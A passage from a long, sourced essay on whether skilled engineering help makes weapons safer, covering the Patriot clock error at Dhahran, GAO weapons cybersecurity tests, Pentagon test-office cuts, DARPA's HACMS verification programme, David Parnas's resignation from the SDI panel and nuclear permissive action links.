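An engineer who repairs a drone to protect the people on the bus assumes that skilled work makes weapons fail less often. Weapons programmes are secretive about their failures, so there is little public evidence on this, and one of the best-documented faults is more than thirty years old.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot anti-missile battery defending the air base there never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

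A Patriot radar first scans its whole beam. Once the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. Detecting the object inside the gate confirms that it is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the missile's signals.

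The gate drifted for the following reasons:

1. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it had reached 36,000.
2. To predict the Scud's position, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which means multiplying it by one tenth.
3. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100... and the pattern never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 bits. It cut off the rest and used a number slightly smaller than one tenth.
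4. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, and by then the error had grown to 0.3433 seconds.
5. GAO's figures imply a missile travelling about two kilometres a second, so an error of a third of a second moved the gate by 687 metres.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
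| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by 50% and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

A prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, so if both times are slightly wrong in the same way, the errors should nearly cancel. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had written a more accurate conversion but had not inserted it everywhere the program needed it. Because of this incomplete repair, the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which made an otherwise harmless error dangerous.

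The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack. Its engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. American commanders decided not to attach data recorders because they thought the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the office in Alabama that maintained the Patriot's software. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

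The shift grows steadily with time, so 20% after eight hours means 50% after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials never used the data to calculate this. They assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries continuously for eight hours or more. They still released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long that was. Crews could have fixed the problem by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport took that long.

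Skilled people had done most of what anyone could ask of them. Israeli users found the fault, and American programmers corrected it within five days. If those programmers had refused to work on missiles, there might have been no correction to deliver. But more talent in the software office would not have made the delivery faster, and the missing calculation was simple arithmetic that nobody thought to do. Even with a perfect clock, the battery might still have missed. A separate GAO review that year found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only a small share of the Patriot's engagements.

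The Patriot is also an unusually easy case for someone with moral doubts about weapons. Its job was to stop missiles from landing on people, so nearly all the harm came from its failures (m was close to 1 in the earlier formula). An engineer who opposed the Gulf War could have repaired the clock with few misgivings.

### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

The Patriot's clock drifted without being attacked. Later weapons had much more software and many more connections to other systems, so an attacker could search them for faults to exploit. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined reports from tests in which Pentagon teams tried to break into weapons still under development. From 2012 to 2017, the teams found faults that could cause a mission to fail in nearly every major programme that went through operational testing.

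Many of the break-ins took little skill. Two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its original password, which the testers looked up online. One system did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

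Operators often failed to notice simulated attacks. One team spent several weeks inside a system without anyone detecting it. When another team rebooted a weapon to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. One system had an intruder alarm that worked, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

When testers returned to one weapon, they found that its developers had corrected only 1 of the 20 faults from an earlier assessment. The testers used the same faults to take control again. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed an error by the contractor. On another weapon, testers exploited ten faults that earlier tests had already reported.

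These examples come from individual weapons, so one in twenty isn't the repair rate for the whole Pentagon. Some of the faults may have been fixed before the weapons reached troops, but the tests probably missed many others. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. A determined enemy could spend months or years, which is why one test official told GAO that the time it took to crack a password meant very little.

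Many programme officials were still confident that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers replied that the extra information made up for the time and money they lacked.

Any competent engineer could have changed a default password, so even fairly ordinary help would in principle have made these weapons much harder to hack. But an engineer who only reported faults might have achieved no more than the testers who reported the twenty faults.

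### The test office since 2025

GAO's account of those tests is now dated, and the Pentagon had begun to tighten its cybersecurity rules by 2014. But problems with buying weapons persist. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver new technology quickly and within budget. The Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapons programmes, and GAO blames poorly executed reforms for its continued reliance on slow, step-by-step development.

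The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the results. Congress set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He said that some of its work was redundant or not required by law, and that it slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he expected to save $300 million a year.

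Sources disagree about how many people the office had before the cuts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that there were 82 civilians, while Breaking Defense reports 106 people in 126 positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian positions that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January, so the office has regained some of the positions it lost. Its cybersecurity unit fell from ten positions to five, then rose to nine, while its land warfare unit fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five.

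The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The cuts came as commercial AI was entering targeting and other military work, which gave testers more to learn.

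People whose office has just lost most of its staff have an obvious reason to say that it needs more people. Defense News also points out that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. The cuts may also have had some of the benefit Hegseth wanted. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could get weapons to troops faster, but warned that the Pentagon could lose a critical independent check.

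This is about the closest publicly known case to a sudden withdrawal of experts from weapons safety, although here the government removed the experts and nobody refused to work. Losing testers means fewer people know which bugs a weapon has, though it adds no bugs because testers don't write the weapon's code. If a test report describes the fault in the drone's tracker, a commander can keep the drone away from bus routes, but if nobody has found the fault, the commander will trust the drone as much as if it worked. In that respect, a shortage of testers can have the same effect as covert underperformance, even if every remaining tester is honest and careful. When an engineer openly refuses to test something, others can at least see that the test is missing, provided that someone insists on seeing a test report before the weapon goes into service.

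Even a well-staffed office can only advise. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for finding cyber faults early, when they are much cheaper to repair, and for a workforce with deep technical expertise. DOT&E had too little data to judge how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems for US Cyber Command, works or would withstand a cyber attack. Its entry on the architecture repeats recommendations from the two previous years' reports. Similarly, GAO (2026) reports that the Pentagon had carried out 17 of the 79 recommendations that GAO considered its highest priorities in May 2025, though these also cover subjects such as fraud and military readiness.

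### HACMS, an experiment with hired attackers

This evidence doesn't show how much difference skilled help makes, because nobody compared the same weapon with and without that help. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came much closer to such a comparison. From 2012 to 2017, it paid specialists to rebuild the software of several vehicles and paid hackers to attack the vehicles before and after the rebuild.

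The specialists used formal verification, in which people write a precise statement of what a program must do, or must never do, and then construct a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A computer checks the proof. Ordinary testing checks the program's results on only some inputs, so it can miss a fault that appears only on an input nobody tried. A verified program can still fail if the statement is wrong or incomplete, or if the proof relies on a false assumption.

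*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on two aircraft: a small hobbyist quadcopter whose software anyone could inspect, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Much of the expertise came from outside the aircraft's manufacturers, from groups including the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and an Australian research group now called Data61. These groups developed their methods on the quadcopter, and people with access to Boeing's private code then applied them to the helicopter.

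For the first round of attacks, the hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. They found serious faults in every vehicle. They could connect to the small drone in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the drone themselves. They also soon controlled the Little Bird's flight computer. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the aircraft was immune to cyber attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website.

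The specialists then rewrote about 80,000 of the small drone's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of it in a new programming language that prevents common memory errors, which hackers often use to run their own code. They proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that any valid message reaching the drone would eventually get through to its motors, since a drone that ignored every message would be secure but useless. The hackers got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and failed to break in.

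For the next, harder test, the specialists deliberately left some unverified software on board to process camera images, because a real manufacturer can rarely replace every line of code. They kept it apart from the flight software with seL4, a small operating-system core that its makers had proved correct. The hackers started with full administrator control of the camera's partition of the computer, as if they had already broken in. They destroyed the camera software on the small drone in flight, but couldn't reach anything the drone needed to fly. They also failed to break out of the camera partition on the Little Bird. DARPA says they tried this during a flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

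This is strong evidence that expert help can make a military vehicle much harder to hijack, because the same attackers worked on the same vehicles before and after, and in the later rounds they had as much information and sometimes more access. In the formula, r was high for this type of malfunction harm.

HACMS had no comparison group, though. DARPA didn't give a team of ordinary engineers the same money, time and freedom to start again, so some of the improvement may have come from those advantages. The attackers also passed their findings to the specialists, who used them to decide what to fix. That is a sensible way to secure a helicopter, but by the later attacks the specialists already knew the attackers' methods.

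The programme left out several dangers. Its rules assumed that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle and that the hardware worked correctly, although a final demonstration did include a disloyal mechanic and a camera with malicious software already on it. The proofs couldn't prevent an enemy from jamming the radio. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report by the team that ran the attacks, credits the specialists with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but it also reports vulnerabilities that remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. Attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the specialists had misjudged how quickly it could slow down. Many aspects of communications security, which had been outside the programme's scope, were still weak. Non-experts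 could also misuse the tools and believe their software was safer than it was.

DARPA says of the Little Bird helicopter that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". That may be true of attempts to take over the helicopter, but the attackers reported finding more than this statement might suggest.

The ground vehicle's crashes illustrate the main limit of the method, which is that a proof can't protect against a mistake in the statement it proves. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that some weapons software could never be made trustworthy, partly because nobody could specify in advance what it would face. The drone engineer has this problem on a smaller scale. Engineers can state precisely that a drone must ignore messages without the right credentials, but they would find it much harder to define mathematically what a bus looks like from the air, in rain, as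 it comes out from behind a building. The HACMS specialists chose to leave the image software unverified, and the tracker is software of that kind. Their methods could stop an enemy from steering the drone, but they wouldn't improve its ability to tell a truck from a bus.

They also did nothing to prevent harm from using the weapons as intended. DARPA describes the Little Bird as a stand-in for a version that American special forces fly, and the agency has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A commander who no longer worries about hijacking may send unmanned vehicles on more missions. Nobody measured whether this happened, so HACMS provides evidence about r but not about g, the growth in use.

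Some of the most valuable work didn't require anyone to join a weapons programme. The makers of seL4 had finished their proof before HACMS began, which was one reason DARPA thought the programme could succeed. They later published seL4 under an open-source licence, and the code for the small drone is public too. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the same methods would protect insulin pumps and pacemakers. Someone who wants to prevent malfunctions without working for an air force could improve widely used tools. But once researchers publish such a tool, they can't stop an air force from using it.

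### What more talent could not fix

HACMS depended on rare skills, which supports the worry that refusals could leave weapons less secure. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were expert in formal methods. Proof tools have become much more automated since then, but the work has been very laborious. The core of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. If a few dozen people with these skills had refused to take part, DARPA might have struggled to replace them.

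GAO's evidence makes it harder to blame refusals for the faults in existing weapons. Most of the programmes and test organisations GAO interviewed for its 2018 review had trouble hiring and keeping cybersecurity staff, but the reasons they gave included a shortage of qualified people and competition from private companies. The best specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year elsewhere, far above government pay. Some offices had filled their posts with people who knew computer security but not radar or aircraft. GAO didn't report that anyone had stayed away for moral reasons. Some people surely do, but raising salaries might bring in far more experts than persuading objectors would.

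Other obstacles would remain even if every post were filled. Information about faults in weapons already in service is usually classified top secret or higher. There is good reason for this, since a list of faults would be very useful to an enemy, but the secrecy also lets designers repeat mistakes that another programme has already discovered. Officials responsible for assessing weapons were not allowed to tell other programmes about the specific faults they found. On one weapon, testers couldn't attack part of the system because it ran on the contractor's corporate network.

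Repairs can be slow for good reasons too. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but a full test of an update could take months, because a faulty one might bring down an aircraft. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular bases. During the Gulf War, installing each new version of the Patriot's software meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, during which it couldn't defend anyone.

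Managers also have reasons to avoid bad news. Test officials said that before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments because they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. More recently, test office staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use a faster purchasing process to avoid some tests. A volunteer can't change a deadline or a contract, and usually can't make a manager read a report.

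In the formula from the first section, r depends on how much malfunction harm comes from faults the engineer would find, how many of those faults the programme would repair, and whether the repairs would arrive in time. Suppose the engineer would find the faults behind half of all malfunction harm. If the programme repaired all of them promptly, r would be 0.5, as in the first row of the earlier table, where refusing was better only if it had more than a 10% chance of stopping the drone. If the programme repaired only one fault in twenty, r would be 0.025. Helping would then reduce deaths from 100 to 99.5, and refusing would be better if it had more than a 0.5% chance of stopping the drone.

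Some of these failures may themselves come from a lack of talent. A programme office with nobody who understands an attack is more likely to dismiss it as unrealistic. Someone who understood the Patriot's software better might have seen at once that a 20% shift after eight hours meant disaster within a day. To separate the effect of talent from other causes, the Pentagon would need to give extra experts to some programmes and not to others, then compare how many faults reached the troops. HACMS can't show how much talent matters, because DARPA brought in better people but also gave them the source code, a budget and the authority to replace most of the software.

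An engineer with that authority, who can change the tracker's code and get the new version installed, may achieve something like the HACMS result, at least for faults that someone can specify. An engineer who can only write a memo about the tracker can do much less for the people on the bus, and so has a weaker reason to join a programme that seems wrong.

Success didn't guarantee that the Pentagon would adopt the methods, either. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits HACMS with inspiring a clause in a defence law that Congress passed in 2018. The clause directed the Pentagon to study the programme's methods, which did not oblige it to use them.

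## The computer scientist who quit missile defence

HACMS worked because its specialists could write down exactly what a helicopter's software must never do. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas told the Pentagon that nobody could do this for a shield against nuclear missiles, and resigned from a panel advising on the shield's computers. He refused to help because he thought no one could ever trust the shield to work, whereas most people who refuse to work on weapons fear that the weapons will be effective.

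President Reagan had asked scientists in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, a research programme on sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. A missile's engines burn for a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Re-entry into the atmosphere, the last stage, may take only 40 seconds. Before the warheads landed, software would have to detect the launch, predict each path, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

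Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, was an obvious person to ask because he held American security clearances and had advised the US Navy since the early 1970s. The office that ran SDI invited him in May 1985 to join the panel at $1,000 a day. He went to the first meeting, spent two weeks writing down the problems, and resigned on 28 June with eight short essays attached to his letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit.

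### Why nobody could trust the software

The essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), start from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In most machines a small change in input produces a small change in output, so an engineer who has tested two loads can be fairly sure about the loads in between. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in input can put it in a state nobody has tested. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, testing a program, releasing it once new faults turn up slowly enough, and repairing it as users find the rest. Parnas had seen this happen in war too. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

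A missile shield would rule out nearly all of this. Its designers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys to decide how to recognise a target, how often to read the sensors and what to filter out as noise. But the Soviet Union would choose the warheads and decoys, and could change some of them on the day of an attack. Nobody could test the complete system realistically without a nuclear war, or repair it during one. The Patriot's programmers had days to correct its clock, while the war Parnas had in mind might last half an hour.

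Engineers often design software to keep going when parts of it fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only when engineers knew from experience which failures to expect, when parts failed rarely and independently, when there was capacity to spare, and when a missed deadline did no lasting damage. He thought none of these conditions would hold for a network under nuclear attack.

He also considered methods that might make the software reliable. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and the shield would need millions. The seL4 proof in HACMS has since covered about 10,000 lines, but his other objection to proof, that nobody could write a specification for an unknown attack, has held up much better. The artificial intelligence of the time copied rules of thumb from human experts, but Parnas doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.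 He had also spent years applying better engineering methods to the software of a Navy jet. That project was supposed to take two to four years and was still running in 1985. It had produced good specifications, but had not yet shown that the methods led to reliable code that ran fast enough. Parnas wrote that he could not build the shield's software even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that.

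The argument is that even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good reason to believe beforehand that it would. Parnas argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that an untrusted shield would not let the United States give up deterrence, so the country would pay for the shield and still live under the threat it was supposed to remove. If leaders did trust it, and took risks in a crisis because of it, a malfunction could do as much harm as any in this field. Anthropic's later argument that AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons has a similar form.

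### Why he thought he had to leave and say so

*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) quotes Parnas's resignation letter, in which he wrote that scientists had a duty to tell the President they had "no technological magic" that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and that the public should know it too. He said he did not object to weapons development in general.

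Several people had told Parnas privately that the software could not be built but that the project should continue because it would pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest, since Americans were spending the money because of the hope they had been offered. He also thought it was a poor way to fund research. He wrote that none of the panel's members had built real battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued.

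The panel's job made it hard for him to stay and dissent. The SDI office had asked the panel to identify the computing problems and recommend research to solve them, and a member who thought the main problem had no solution could recommend very little in good conscience. His name on the report would also have helped to legitimize the programme. Resigning quietly would have kept his name off the report, but it would have left the public believing the shield would work.

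Professional codes partly support Parnas. Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist who built a teaching course around the dispute, quotes several in *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002). One requires software engineers to inform the client promptly if a project is likely to fail. Another requires computing professionals not to let misleading information on a matter of public concern go unchallenged. But these are duties to disclose, and Parnas could have met them without resigning, for example by publishing a minority report.

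Parnas never claimed that people should always refuse to work on weapons. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he ruled out working on nuclear weapons but not on more precise weapons that would spare bystanders, and he agreed with Einstein that refusing could sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies. By then he no longer saw the US military as a force for security and no longer wanted contracts with it. But he had worked on Navy weapons for over a decade, which counts against the suspicion that he resigned for political reasons. The arguments in his essays don't depend on his politics in any case.

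### The panel that stayed

The other members met for 17 days that summer and reported in December, thanking Parnas among the people who had helped them. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the hardware and software for a shield were feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years. But the panel called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and judged all the contractors' designs it had seen to be inadequate.

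The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, for less than 5% of the total cost. They had also stayed too close to an earlier study that described an ideal system with one shared database tracking every object in the sky. The panel thought such a database would make the software needlessly hard to write and test. Missile defence doesn't need its data to be as consistent as a bank's, where one lost transaction makes the books wrong. If two weapons fire at the same warhead, the system only wastes a shot.

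The panel wanted satellites to work in small "battle groups" that could act largely by themselves. Each group would handle its own sensor data, pass only summaries up a chain of command, and receive general orders from above. The panel found that close coordination across the whole system would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases and would cause many of the difficulties in testing.

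The panel proposed testing the shield in the same way as America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had ever fired all at once either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect roughly 80% of the missiles to work in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test a few and estimate how the whole shield would perform. The panel also recommended running very fast simulations and feeding simulated attacks to the real satellites once they were in orbit.

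This improves on the contractors' designs, and it would stop a crash in one group from spreading. But groups that run the same program aren't fully independent, because they share its errors. Suppose ten groups each face 100 warheads and each stops 80 in tests, so that the shield should stop 800 out of 1,000. If the Soviet Union uses a decoy that the program mistakes for a warhead, all ten groups will make the same mistake within minutes of each other, and the total could fall close to zero. Tests against the expected decoys would never reveal this. That December, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

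The two sides also judged the shield against different goals. Parnas took the President at his word and asked whether it could make nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel wanted a shield good enough to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and did not expect early versions to be near-perfect. A defence can create that doubt even if its owner isn't sure it would work. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain, traces part of the confusion to these two readings of Reagan's speech.

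### Computer scientists who disagreed

Charles Seitz, a panel member from Caltech, said in July 1985 that he wasn't convinced either way about whether the software was feasible. After the summer's work, he and the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, defended its feasibility in a public debate at MIT. Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well, and that a system whose modules follow its chain of command is easier to build and test. Cohen told the Senate subcommittee that the job needed no breakthrough in software. He suspected that critics had turned to software because progress on sensors and other technology had weakened their earlier objections.

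Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories said at the same hearing that the telephone network was more reliable than any of its parts and a shield could tolerate errors in the same way. Parnas replied that people used the telephone network every day and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy went further in draft statements from July 1985, which survive in SAILDART's *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file from Stanford's old AI laboratory. He wrote that no law of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable. He argued that engineers already relied on emergency routines that were too dangerous to test live, and that simulations could be harsher than any actual attack. He noted that AT&T's switching program was about as long as the shield's would be, and that it had worked when the company turned it on, without an end-to-end test. He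 also pointed out that the Soviet Union's own decoys and other countermeasures would depend on programs that were hard to debug.

McCarthy was right that there is no such law and that nobody yet knew what the shield's software would have to do. But the second point supports Parnas's case at least as much as McCarthy's, and even a very harsh simulation contains only the tricks its programmers have thought of. Bowyer concluded that Seitz had not refuted the technical argument. Seitz had explained how to build a shield, but not how to find out whether it met its requirements.

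In *Star Wars Software* (1986), a reply in *Science*, Cohen and Seitz complained that Parnas and another critic were each on a "crusade" and were addressing their own concerns instead of the panel's report, which dealt only with technical and management questions. They had a point, since the panel never promised what Reagan had. But the public had heard Reagan's speech, and few people would read a technical report.

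### What the resignation changed

According to SAILDART's *Statement on SDI* (1985), another draft from McCarthy's files, *Science* reported within a month that the resignation had brought to light a controversy among computer scientists. The MIT debate and the Senate hearing that followed did not produce agreement. *Speaking as scientists*, a history of the dispute, finds that physicists reached some consensus on SDI by appealing to laws of nature, while computing professionals stayed divided between theory and practice.

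In the law that funded SDI for the 1986 fiscal year, Congress ordered an independent study of the programme from its research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment. The accompanying report required the study to examine whether the software was feasible. The timing suggests that Parnas's resignation helped prompt this, but other experts had raised the same doubts, and the Pentagon's own advisers had already called software a central difficulty. Nothing on record shows that Congress would have left software out of the study if Parnas had stayed on the panel.

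Parnas and Seitz both served on the study's advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) reached a conclusion much closer to Parnas's view. It found a "significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, losing at least 90% of its performance. It added that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many repairs, which counts against McCarthy's example. The SDI office answered that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defences without complete tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* overstated the finding by presenting failure as likely, when the study had found only a probability large enough to take seriously.

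An effect on funding is much harder to find. Congress had already cut $400 million from SDI's budget request the year before, and Mohr reported in July 1985 that it would probably cut at least $700 million more. A June 1985 press clipping in the Reagan Library (1985) collection records that the Senate had just rejected, by 57 to 38, a proposal to cut more than $1 billion from the programme. The earlier cut and the Senate vote both came before the public knew about the resignation, so later cuts can't simply be credited to it.

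The design moved in the direction the Eastport group wanted. The SDI office endorsed the group's advice to develop the software and the overall system together, and in 1988 it set up a National Test Bed for simulations. By 1990, according to Adams, the office had replaced its planned space-based interceptors with "Brilliant Pebbles", small interceptors meant to operate with considerable independence. The people who stayed have the better claim to credit for these changes. Public criticism may have made the office more willing to listen to them, but nobody has shown that it did.

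The United States never deployed the shield Reagan described. It was meant to stop a Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Research on smaller defences continued, and Bowyer cites an estimate that total American spending on missile defence had reached $100 billion by 2001. The software still depended on assumptions about what an enemy would do. When an engineer accused the contractor TRW of hiding the failure of software meant to distinguish warheads from decoys, a review team found that the software worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

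### What he could have done by staying

Parnas knew that an insider can stop a bad project because he had helped stop one. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer, and he thought the design was inept. Over several years, he and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory persuaded senior officers that the computer was a waste of money.

Those officers could cancel the computer, but the SDI panel could only advise an office whose purpose was to pursue missile defence. The President had already announced that goal on television. If Parnas had stayed, he might have made the report's conclusion more cautious or added a dissent. He probably couldn't have improved the engineering much, because the remaining members saw for themselves that the contractors' designs were bad. In the earlier formula, r was small. If Parnas was right, no amount of help could make the shield trustworthy,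 and if the panel was right, it could find a better design without him.

He also kept most of the influence he might have lost. Unlike the Axon board members, he went on to argue his case before the Senate and to advise Congress's own study. He kept his military contracts too, though he had expected to lose them all. His case therefore counts against the worry that refusing to help makes a system less safe. But the shield's software never went into service, so his case can't show what happens to a working system without its best critic. His public criticism was itself a form of software assurance, because he told the people paying for the system how little confidence they could have in it.

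Few engineers could do the same. Parnas had more than 20 years of research behind him, a record of weapons work that made it hard to dismiss him as a pacifist, and a university post to return to. He was also free to publish, because everything the panel discussed as a group was unclassified. An engineer who finds that a secret drone can't tell a truck from a bus may be unable to report it to anyone but a manager without breaking the law.

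## Sharing nuclear locks with rivals, and withholding them

Parnas withdrew from a weapons programme that was paying him to help. Governments face a similar choice when a rival already has nuclear weapons. A thief, a rebellious officer or a fire could set off a weapon against its owner's wishes, and the United States has spent decades developing technology to prevent this. American officials told the Soviet Union about some of it in the 1960s and later shared more advanced work with Russia, but they refused to give the advanced locks to China and Pakistan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared these four decisions in "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024). The officials who refused did so mostly for strategic and legal reasons, but they took the same risk as an engineer who refuses on moral grounds, because the weapons would exist anyway and might be less safe without their help.

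### How the locks work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed it largely because of concerns about its own allies. Around 1960 an American inspection team visited an airfield in Germany and found a plane on the runway carrying American nuclear bombs, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot for trying to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team who later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, American officials wanted PALs in case an ally seized a weapon or someone made a "psychotic" attempt to fire one.

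The first PALs were simple switches that kept a weapon's circuits open until someone entered a four-digit code. A thief with enough time could try all 10,000 codes, or open the casing and wire around the switch.

Later locks are much harder to guess or bypass. They take codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. A thief who gets ten tries at a six-digit code has one chance in 100,000. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon and wrapped some weapons in a skin that ruins them if anyone pierces it. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, New York Times, 2007) reports that in some designs the disabled lock sets off a small explosion that makes the warhead useless. An engineer could add an early lock to almost any bomb, but fitting a later one requires detailed knowledge of how the weapon fires.

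Environmental sensing devices protect mainly against accidents. The device in a missile's warhead prevents it from arming until it has sensed hard acceleration, free fall through space and then slowing in the atmosphere. A warhead that falls off a truck therefore stays safe, and a thief would need to steal the missile too in order to set off the warhead. American designers add a second barrier that opens only when the crew sends a particular signal. If each barrier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, which is the American requirement. That figure would be far too low if a fire could defeat both barriers at once.

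These measures reduce malfunction harm by preventing accidental explosions and keeping weapons under their owners' control, but they don't restrain a leader who has the codes and wants to use the weapons.

Locks also work only if people install and use them. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in Europe had no PALs. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking code at its missile silos to eight zeros. The Air Force has disputed this.

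### The Soviet Union and Russia

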